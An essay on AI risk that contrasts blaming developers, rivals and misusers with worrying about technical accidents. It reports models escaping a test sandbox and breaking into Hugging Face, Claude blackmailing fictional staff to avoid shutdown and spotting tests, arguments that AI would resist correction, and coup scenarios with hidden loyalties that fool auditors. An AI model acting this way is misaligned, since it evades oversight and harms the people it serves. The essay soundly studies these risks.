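# Actors, Rivals and Blame versus Technical Accidents: How AI Safety Divides Its Attention

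## Two ways of describing what could go wrong with AI

People who worry about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) ask two kinds of question. The first is about people: who builds the most capable systems, who might abuse them, which country leads, and who should answer for the damage when something fails. The second is about the technology, mainly whether anyone can build a very capable system that does what its makers intend. Many researchers and officials take both seriously but disagree about how much concern, money and expertise each deserves. Their answers shape which laws they back and which research they fund.

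A single hypothetical case can be described in both ways. Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to the operator of a regional electricity grid. The operator tells the agent to keep the number of reported outages as low as possible. One January, the agent lowers the number by switching off the sensors that report outages. Staff in the control room see a healthy grid while hospitals lose power, and two hundred people die. The company had cut its testing of the agent from six months to six weeks because a competitor was about to release a similar product.

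Actor-centred framing describes AI risk mainly through particular developers, states or malicious users, and what they want or deserve. Accident-centred framing describes it mainly through technical failure that would occur whoever built the system. For example, a company might build an AI system to keep a power grid working, only for the system to keep the number of reported outages low instead. Under the first framing, this might be a story about reckless executives who knew that testing mattered but cut it to win a race, leaving strangers to bear the risk. Under the second, it might be a story about a system that did not do what its designers meant, a fault that a slower, more careful firm using the same methods could also have released.

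People who accept the prosecutor's account will want fines, legal liability, or a pact between competitors not to cut tests. Those who accept the engineer's will want better ways to specify goals, sensors the agent cannot reach, and perhaps a rule keeping agents off power grids until both exist. A compulsory testing period would appeal to both groups. But the extra four and a half months of testing would have saved lives only if the company's tests could have found the fault, which is a technical question.

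In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when the models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quoted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who took the event as a warning not to make models smarter and thought that heeding it would probably need global collaboration.

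Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject that vocabulary. They use OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct what happened. Staff noticed forbidden internet access on May 26 and shut nothing down. On June 27, after an alert, staff advised that the test run could continue. On July 5, another alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level access to an internal system. OpenAI applied partial fixes and resumed the tests on July 7, days before the break-in. It did not shut down the research models until July 23. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start from these decisions and treat the event as a conventional failure of safeguards.

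Their chronology is good evidence that managers had several chances to stop, but it does not explain why the agents looked for a way out, which is what worries Soares. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold companies responsible for what their agents do, and want both better-behaved models and stronger external safeguards.

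### Accident, misuse and structure

The standard terms for sorting such cases come largely from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its developers and users did not intend, up to loss of control over it. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance by faking video for a political campaign or fitting drones with explosives and target recognition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that analysts at the time sorted nearly everything into these two categories. They proposed adding a structural perspective because both categories draw attention to the last step before a harm. Structural risk comes from incentives and competition, and would remain even if any one person or firm behaved differently.

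In one of their examples, nothing malfunctions and nobody has bad intentions. If AI helped states track each other's missile submarines, each government would have reason to fear losing its ability to strike back, and even a government with defensive aims might escalate early in a crisis. A calmer leader would still face most of that pressure.

The choice of category also affects whom a government asks for advice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people focused on misuse look to fields such as biotechnology, which have long dealt with research that can be used to help or harm people, while people focused on accidents look to machine learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, who study how wars and other bad outcomes happen without anyone intending them.

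The categories overlap in practice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. In that definition a structural cause leads to an accident, and the invented grid disaster fits it well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) states that its risk areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. It gives the hypothetical example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

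Shah and colleagues also divide accidents into misalignment, where the system in some sense knows that its developer did not intend the harm, and mistakes, where the system did not foresee the harm. An agent that overloads a power line without knowing that the line needs repair has made a mistake, while the agent that switched off the sensors looks more like a case of misalignment. They make this distinction because they think ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes. They leave structural risks out of their plan because a developer can do little about them alone. Dafoe is one of the paper's authors, so the group knew of the idea.

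The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs and weakened critical thinking. They are often confused with structural risks such as competitive pressure on developers, which the report discusses mostly under the difficulties of managing risk. People can still be held responsible for accidents, though the label is often taken to excuse everyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) matches types of risk with countermeasures, and for unintentional harm it lists better accountability mechanisms alongside the analysis of why systems fail.

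### Alignment, control and politics

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It is difficult partly because developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce. They train a modern system on very large numbers of examples, adjusting it whenever it scores badly, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways alignment can fail. In goal misspecification, developers set a target that is an imperfect stand-in for what they want, such as the number of reported outages. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

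Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, and that people might still control a misaligned one with enough safeguards. One branch of research on accidents therefore tries to give systems the right goals, and the other builds monitors, locks and off-switches to contain systems whose goals are wrong.

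"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel set a lower bar in September 2026, requiring only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says such events are already happening and gives the OpenAI case as an example. That case does not meet the stricter definition, because OpenAI eventually shut the models down. It arguably meets the panel's, though for several weeks staff made little effort to stop the models.

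*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that loss of control does not have to begin with misalignment. Someone could deliberately direct a system to escape oversight. People under competitive pressure could also hand over one decision after another until nobody can check the results.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to reach a situation in which the people and institutions that such AI empowers use it for the common good, and it would remain even if the control problem were completely solved. A single policy can help with one problem and worsen the other. For example, Bostrom argued that publishing AI code freely would narrow the gap between competitors, making it less likely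 that a small group monopolises the benefits but harder for the leader to pause for safety work.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI superior to humans in nearly every intellectual task would pose a risk of takeover if misaligned, and would give its controllers unprecedented power if aligned. A dictator, for example, could rely on an aligned AI to follow orders. The two philosophers do not consider this dilemma inescapable, because they think some alignment methods need not make misuse easier, but they judge that many current ones plausibly do.

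In his 2021 Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky called the two rival strategies the caution frame and the competition frame. The caution frame focuses on how and how fast people build powerful AI, and the competition frame on who builds it first. People who favour caution tend to want slower development and friendlier relations between great powers. People who favour competition often want to speed up a particular country or laboratory, so each group can regard the other's work as harmful. Karnofsky takes both frames seriously, though he expects people to overrate competition. The caution frame covers more than technical accidents. His list of bad outcomes puts misaligned AI first, followed by a world in which coalitions with perfectly obedient AI race or fight one another. Neither frame implies a single policy, since a cautious person might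 want one country to hurry now to gain a lead long enough to slow down later.

### What attention to actors can mean

Competition between countries is only one reason to think about actors, and writers often fail to distinguish three such reasons. People who fear a rival worry that a particular country or company will get powerful AI first, so they try to speed up their own side or hold back the other. People who fear a malicious user worry that a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state will use an available system to do harm. To prevent this, Shah and colleagues propose vetted access, monitoring of use, and security against theft of the model. People who blame a developer hold a company responsible for harm it has caused or risked, which leads to investigations, lawsuits and liability rules.

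Fear of foreign rivals, blame of developers and fear of malicious users can conflict. A senator who fears a foreign rival may want to help the same company that a senator angry about the Hugging Face break-in wants to punish. These concerns also differ in how much they contribute to understanding accidents. Blaming a developer can contribute more than fearing a rival, which adds nothing, because an inquiry into a failed safeguard has to establish how it failed. Fear of malicious users falls somewhere in between, and it can help a developer avoid blame. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies call their systems autonomous when a harm is spectacular, and mere tools that an operator misused when it is mundane.

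"Attention" is ambiguous too. It can mean public concern and discussion, money, research staff, or the time legislators and regulators spend on a subject. Crowding out happens when a gain for one issue causes a loss for another, and it may happen with one of these four kinds of attention but not the others.

Political time is probably the scarcest resource. By November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues could list inquiries into the OpenAI incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four attorneys general acting individually. Officials working on those inquiries have less time for anything else. Public concern isn't necessarily limited in this way, since a single frightening event can make people more worried about both careless companies and uncontrollable machines.

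The two concerns compete only partly for money. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with tight budgets not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources to it from risks with stronger evidence, so they accept that a small agency faces a real trade-off. But they add that tests of a model's ability to persuade people, or to copy itself to new computers, are relevant to both misuse and loss of control, so the same spending can address both. Whether the concerns compete for staff depends largely on skills. A ministry that hires trade lawyers to write export controls doesn't take anyone away from alignment research, but a laboratory that moves an engineer from alignment to blocking malicious users does.

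### Four views

People who put accidents first, as Soares does, hold that a sufficiently capable misaligned system would be a disaster whoever controlled it, so who builds it matters little until someone solves the control problem. This view depends heavily on alignment being hard. People who think the builder matters most usually expect alignment to be manageable. If the system will do what its owner wants, the outcome depends on the owner's wishes, and the political problem becomes the main concern.

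A third group, including Nguyen and colleagues, blames developers. They point to known safeguards that a company had and did not use. Their case is strongest where managers overrode documented warnings, and weaker where competent engineers following good practice would also have missed the danger. Those who blame incentives, in the spirit of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, would ask whether another company under the same pressure would have acted in much the same way, and would look to regulation or international agreements that bind all competitors at once. The two groups often support the same law, because liability punishes one firm and a credible threat of it changes the incentives of the others.

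## The case for putting technical accidents first

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the fullest defence of putting accidents first, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit of which Soares is president. Their book is about artificial superintelligence, an AI system that would outperform every human at almost every mental task. No such system exists. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds one using methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth, including its builders. Their argument rests on a series of premises, and a reader can accept some while doubting others.

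### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares start by forecasting that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists their reasons. Company executives say openly that they are trying to build it, and they would profit if they succeeded. AI systems could take over much of the research. No law of physics keeps machines below human ability.

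The argument depends mainly on the premise that developers cannot choose the goals such a system will pursue. Engineers cannot tell from a trained model's weights how it will act in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to parents, who know how to make a baby but cannot tell from its DNA how it will behave. They also argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks trains it to pursue goals, in the ordinary sense that a chess program tries to win. Those goals will probably differ from the ones its trainers intended, just as evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream.

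A system with the wrong goals would also resist correction. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in November 2025 that a system will do better at whatever it is trying to do if it keeps running, has more resources and prevents anyone from changing its objective (Canadian House of Commons, 2025). So it could fight an attempt to switch it off without anything like a human fear of death. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose that fight as badly as cavalry from 1825 would lose to a modern army.

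Finally, engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, but the first serious AI failure would kill them before they could fix it. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development with Chernobyl, where the operators neglected careful safety manuals for a reactor that physicists understood well. AI developers have no such manual, so being conscientious would not save them.

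If all of this is right, the builder's character doesn't matter. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." The result would be the same whether a democracy or a dictatorship built the AI. Everyone who had lost the race would share that result, so the competitors are fighting over something none of them could use.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw practical advice from this in *Aligned to whom?*, another page of the supplement. They want world leaders to settle whether to rush towards superintelligence before discussing what to do with a safe one. They worry that debating the second question makes superintelligence look like a prize, which gives a government a reason to hurry if it believes the first builder gets to decide the future. Their own answer to the second question is coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act,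 roughly, on what all living humans would agree on if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. But because people who disagree about religion and politics can still agree that they don't want to die, they ask readers not to let arguments over that question, including over their own proposal, delay an agreement to stop.

Bourgon followed this advice in Ottawa. He called disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs real and important, then set them aside to talk about superintelligence. When a member asked about a moratorium, he replied that one actor slowing down does little to stop others from building a dangerous system. He wants governments to build what MIRI calls an off-switch, the legal and technical capacity to halt work on the most powerful general systems if they agree to do so. He would leave self-driving cars and today's chatbots alone. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) still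 held that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" built superhuman AI with present methods. On this view, states matter a great deal as potential signatories to an agreement to halt such work.

### OpenAI and Dr. Evil

Ten years before the book, OpenAI's founders faced the same choice of what to worry about. Litigation later made their emails public, and they are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. A month later he described the mission as building the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which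 seemed to him the safest version of the future. He also wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of it.

Musk did fear the machines themselves. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also from the book's supplement, quotes a New York Times account of his quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". In the emails, though, Musk mostly fears a competitor. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

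OpenAI's founders announced the organization on December 11, 2015. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything it developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower someone like Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably do the same. He feared a single AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, that either went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands. He was proposing wide distribution as a remedy for both accidents and deliberate misuse.

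The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied six days after the announcement in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He complained that everyone in the interview was discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as though it were a microwave. He wrote that if Dr. Evil really managed to use one, people should "cry tears of joy", because any usable control over the first superintelligence would be more than they had a right to expect.

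He proposed a different pair of characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is quicker, so the hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. Publishing the research destroys that hope, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the AI on while Dr. Good is still testing, and the most careless person in the world then sets the pace for everyone.

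Alexander said that this argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from feeble to superhuman too quickly for anyone to adjust. The second is that AI is difficult to control. Google can patch Google Maps when it tells people to drive off cliffs, but a system more capable than its makers might not let them patch it. Alexander conceded that if progress is slow and control is easy, the world will have many roughly equal AIs, and people will "have to worry about who controls" them. In that case, OpenAI's plan would make sense.

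He worried much less about concentrated power. He expected governments to break up an AI monopoly as they had threatened to break up Microsoft, and he was not very concerned about Google taking over the world. This is the weakest part of the essay, since a government can only break up a company it is still stronger than. He did think Dr. Evil would become a serious problem in one case, where an AI quickly outgrows the US military while still obeying its owner. But he thought publishing would be a mistake in that case too, because it would give Dr. Evil the research.

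In 2015, Alexander thought that the most important fact about a builder was how careful it was, and that if Dr. Good finished first, the result would be "a good AI". Yudkowsky and Soares now think that Dr. Good would fail too, at least with present methods, and that no present builder is careful enough for differences in care to matter.

### What became of the openness

On January 2, 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published version sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, answered the same morning. He agreed that in a hard takeoff, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, it would make sense "to start being less open". He read the "Open" in OpenAI as a promise that everyone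 would benefit from AI once it existed, and said that sharing the science was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". In March, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed telling Wired that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Brockman and Sutskever refused that September. They told him that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", AGI being artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Musk worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could become a dictator, and they did not want a structure that would let Musk become one. In January 2018, shortly before Musk left, Brockman wrote to him that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone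 dies" and urged him to support more work on safety.

Brockman's eight words state Yudkowsky and Soares's position. They come from an email that also asked for roughly 900 staff by the end of 2020 and predicted that OpenAI would solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. That confidence about safety let him believe both that accidents came first and that OpenAI should grow as fast as possible. OpenAI (2024) chose these messages for publication while fighting Musk in court, so the selection probably favours OpenAI. Still, a sentence that makes OpenAI look this ambitious is hard to explain as public relations.

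OpenAI went on to keep its best models closed, for reasons that had less and less to do with Dr. Amoral. In October 2022 Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a small language model before a rival did, in an email that came out at trial (Willison, 2026). He thought this would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". By early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with open models, he was saying that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Fortune, 2025). That August the company released two models whose weights anyone could download, but kept the methods behind its most advanced systems secret. In *Open weights and AI for all*, OpenAI justified the release as a way to build AI infrastructure on "democratic rails", an argument about which countries' models the world should use.

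In Musk's lawsuit, his lawyers told the jury that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology or put safety first as the founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. This left open whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), the evidence revealed the power struggles and profit motives that the industry's leaders had once warned about.

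All this is only partial proof that Alexander was right. The founders wanted to stop Google from being the only company with powerful AI, and it is not the only one. Alexander's fear has not been tested, because nobody has built a superintelligence. His prediction about careless builders is also harder to test on OpenAI now, because a builder like his Dr. Amoral can download a model close to the best without OpenAI's help. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the four best models in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open, with open models about four months behind.

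### Fighting over a poisoned banana

Many people first respond to talk of alignment by asking whose values the AI would be aligned with. In an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how Yudkowsky's followers tend to react to this question. They have just explained that everyone is about to die, and they think their listener has turned to monkey politics, "fighting over the poisoned banana". Carlsmith has some sympathy for this complaint. He calls "aligned with whom?" a potentially divisive and "race-spurring frame" that won't matter if everybody ends up dead, and he agrees that people sometimes need to put down their quarrels and face a common enemy.

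He thinks the question deserves an answer anyway, because of how Yudkowsky argues for distrusting AI. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile. Two sets of values can agree in all ordinary cases and still diverge at the extremes, so a superintelligence whose values are slightly wrong may produce a future with almost nothing good in it.

That argument also applies to people, because their values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeated one perfect experience forever, which is Yudkowsky's example of a future that has lost its worth. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who mainly want to end suffering, about most everyday decisions. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Taken far enough, the reasoning implies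 that people should trust nobody else with absolute power, and perhaps not even the person they will be next year. An optimist can reply that humans would converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

He still expects that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that turned it into paperclips. He concludes from the comparison that alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. People have never shared one set of values. They live together through laws, checks and balances and other limits that spare them from finding out what their neighbours would do as dictators. He adds that this is not much comfort, since AI may upset those balances, and all humans could be dead even in a world of many competing AIs.

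Yudkowsky and Soares agree with more of this than their banana metaphor suggests. They say they don't want to hand absolute power to any mind that would crush all others, and their own proposal is meant to benefit all living humans because that seemed the obvious choice for rivals to agree on. Their dispute with Carlsmith is mainly about timing. Postponing the question of who rules does no harm if superintelligence is certain to kill whoever builds it, but it could do a lot of harm if some people can build it and survive.

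### If some builders can keep control

The argument is weakest where Yudkowsky and Soares claim that no builder, however careful, could keep control. Kraus doubts that they have shown this. They expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to kill everyone, so that methods tested on the weaker AIs would fail on the stronger one. Kraus sees no proof of such a break. Without it, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Today's systems provide mixed evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped an upgrade called GPT-6.1 Astra before selling it because the model frequently ignored instructions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

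Suppose a builder has probability *c* of keeping control of its AI, and would then create a world of quality *v*, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a loss of control counts as 0. The expected value of that builder winning is *c* × *v*. If *c* is close to 0 for everybody, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, the expected value is close to 0 whoever wins, so there is little point in arguing about *v*. If *c* is close to 1 for everybody, the expected value depends almost entirely on *v*, and the remaining problem is political.

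When control is partial, both numbers matter. Suppose a well-meaning company has a *v* of 0.9 but has rushed, so its *c* is only 0.2. A more selfish company has a *v* of 0.5 but has taken its time, so its *c* is 0.6. Multiplying the two numbers gives the selfish company 0.30 and the well-meaning one 0.18, so the selfish company is the better winner. It is a version of Alexander's Dr. Good who is careful but not especially good. If the slow company were instead a tyrant with a *v* of 0.1, its score would fall to 0.06, and the well-meaning company would be right to rush. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that under partial control it is reasonable to care who wins, and that how careful they are should be part of that judgment.

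The case for putting accidents first also still partly holds when control is only partial. If a single loss of control anywhere would be a disaster, every builder has to succeed. With five builders, each having an independent 90 percent chance of keeping control, the chance that none of them fails is only about 59 percent. An agreement that binds all of them is then worth having, even though each looks fairly safe alone. The argument is weaker if one failure isn't enough to cause a disaster. Kraus points out that a rogue system might face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents, some of which would oppose it.

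Even if a careful developer wins the race, a careless rival could still build an uncontrolled system a few months later. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, discusses Yudkowsky's example of an act drastic enough to prevent this, which is to release tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI depends. Yudkowsky meant the example to illustrate scale, and he accepts that nothing so drastic is politically acceptable. Rivals would have good reason to fear a winner with that power. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks people who want their own side to race what a lead of a year or two would achieve if other countries, now sure that the thing is possible, hurried after it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that would justify a race, above all that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, also imply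 that racing risks war between great powers.

Alexander has since given more attention to who wins the AI race than he did in 2015. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), he conceded that the more important AI turns out to be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. He then looked at how far safety measures would set America back in that race, and found the effect so small that he could not be sure they would set it back at all.

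## The case for attending to who builds and controls AI

Alexander concedes that it matters who gets powerful AI first, and the opposing case begins there. Its proponents worry about what a builder would do with an AI it could control. Some fear a foreign dictatorship, and others fear a few people in their own country or a lone terrorist with a rented AI. Hardly any dismiss accidents, and several think the danger of an accident is one of the best reasons to care who is ahead.

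### A lead for democracies

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument about states most bluntly in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence would work like billions of tireless scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technologies such as guided bombs, sensors and stealth aircraft. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create as wide a gap, and might let the leader destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could respond.

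A dictator could use the same technology at home. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a rebellion, and Aschenbrenner expects obedient robots to remove that check. He fears that the Chinese Communist Party would then rule forever. He assumes that China will make an all-out effort to catch up, and gives two reasons to think it could succeed. China has built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal the key methods from poorly guarded American laboratories.

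He writes that he believes in freedom because "I don't know what the right values are", and he would rather trust experiment, competition and the correction of errors. His preference for democracies therefore doesn't depend on their having better values or on Americans being better people than anyone else. This is the strongest part of his case, because it assumes only that a permanent dictatorship would be bad at finding out it was wrong.

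Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes accidents less likely. He expects the greatest danger to come when AI systems start to improve themselves very quickly, and he thinks the leader may then need to stop for, say, six months to check that it can still trust them. A country two months ahead would lose the race by stopping that long, but a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, as he puts it, and still be eighteen months ahead.

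Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to provide the same breathing space. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could win everything. He would offer rivals a deal only once America was clearly going to win. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in their affairs.

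Aschenbrenner concedes a good deal about accidents. Immediately before his chapter on China, he spends about twenty pages on the control of superhuman systems, which he calls an unsolved problem. He says that things "could very easily go off the rails" if AI improves too quickly. But he also calls the problem solvable, and his strategy depends on that, because a lead is useless if nobody can solve the problem in the extra time it provides.

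Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies should lead in AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would want to know what these people wanted, who could hire them, and whether a government or company owned them.

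Amodei ranks the possible owners of advanced AI by how much he fears them. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come second because AI needs so few people to operate it that a government could evade the usual safeguards against turning its army and spies on its own citizens. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, and AI companies come fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to admit as the head of one.

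Amodei's main proposal is to refuse to sell China advanced chips, the tools for making them, or data centres. He thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and that the decisive period will probably fall within those years. Democracies could then use their lead to build AI more carefully, while laws restrained the race between their own companies. This is a safer way to gain time than building the American power plants and data centres that Aschenbrenner insists on, because slowing the follower doesn't require the leader to hurry. Aschenbrenner supports the chip controls too. Amodei has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, although he also asks for laws that would bind Anthropic.

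Amodei discusses accidents first among his five kinds of risk, and at length. He doesn't think training inevitably produces systems that seek power. But he reports that in laboratory tests Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were going to shut it down, and that one version could tell when it was being tested. He concludes that misalignment has "a measurable probability of happening", and that taking time to prevent it is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of dictatorships.

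### Coups with obedient machines

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about the danger from democratic governments and AI companies. The three start from the fact that every ruler depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. This spreads power through society, even under a dictator. If AI could do these people's jobs, one person could rule without them.

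The simplest way for a leader to seize power with AI is to do it openly. A head of state could insist that military AI put his commands above the law, perhaps while officials were rushing to match a foreign army. Once robots had replaced enough soldiers, he could cancel elections and use machines to replace anyone who went on strike.

To seize power, the head of a company would have to work secretly. He could order AI researchers who answer only to him to train a system that appears to serve the public but actually serves him. Each system would build a successor with the same hidden loyalty, until an army bought one of them. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use millions of copies to plan a takeover, design weapons and hack military robots. They might need to capture only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

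Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar combine these routes in a story set in 2030. The US government puts all its advanced AI work under Dr. Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his staff with AIs that obey only him. He is afraid of what the Pentagon will do with his technology, so he has his AIs hide the same loyalty in every later system. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

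The evidence for hidden loyalty is real but limited. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. The story also depends on each generation passing the loyalty to the next without any auditor noticing, which is a much bigger assumption. Reeves avoids detection because his project is far ahead of everyone who might inspect it, so the plot is much less likely where several developers have similar abilities.

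Less than a year after the report came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it considered too dangerous for public release. *The coup that arrived early* goes too far in claiming that the report's scenarios then began to look like a description of the present, since withholding a model from the public is very different from using it against a government. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* makes the narrower, more convincing point that such a model reduces the number of conspirators needed to cause targeted disruption. Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from terrorists, but it also concentrates the model's power among fewer people.

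The report's summary calls coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". It describes the two as similar dangers with similar remedies, and suggests that people who doubt misalignment might accept the risk of a coup as a reason to slow down.

Readers of the summary objected that if a human takeover would be much less bad than an AI takeover, and would prevent one by ending the race, stopping it might do more harm than good. One contributor to the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* replied that anybody attempting a coup would make an AI takeover more likely, by training AIs to fool auditors, putting them in the army without proper safeguards, and carrying out plans they didn't fully understand. Another reply is that many protections work against both dangers. An audit that looks for a chief executive's secret instructions can also find goals that nobody intended, and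 security that stops an insider from tampering with a model also makes it harder for a misaligned model to corrupt its successor. The clearest exception is a single national project, which the same contributor guesses would lower the risk of misalignment and raise the risk of a coup.

### Would a human ruler be worse than a machine?

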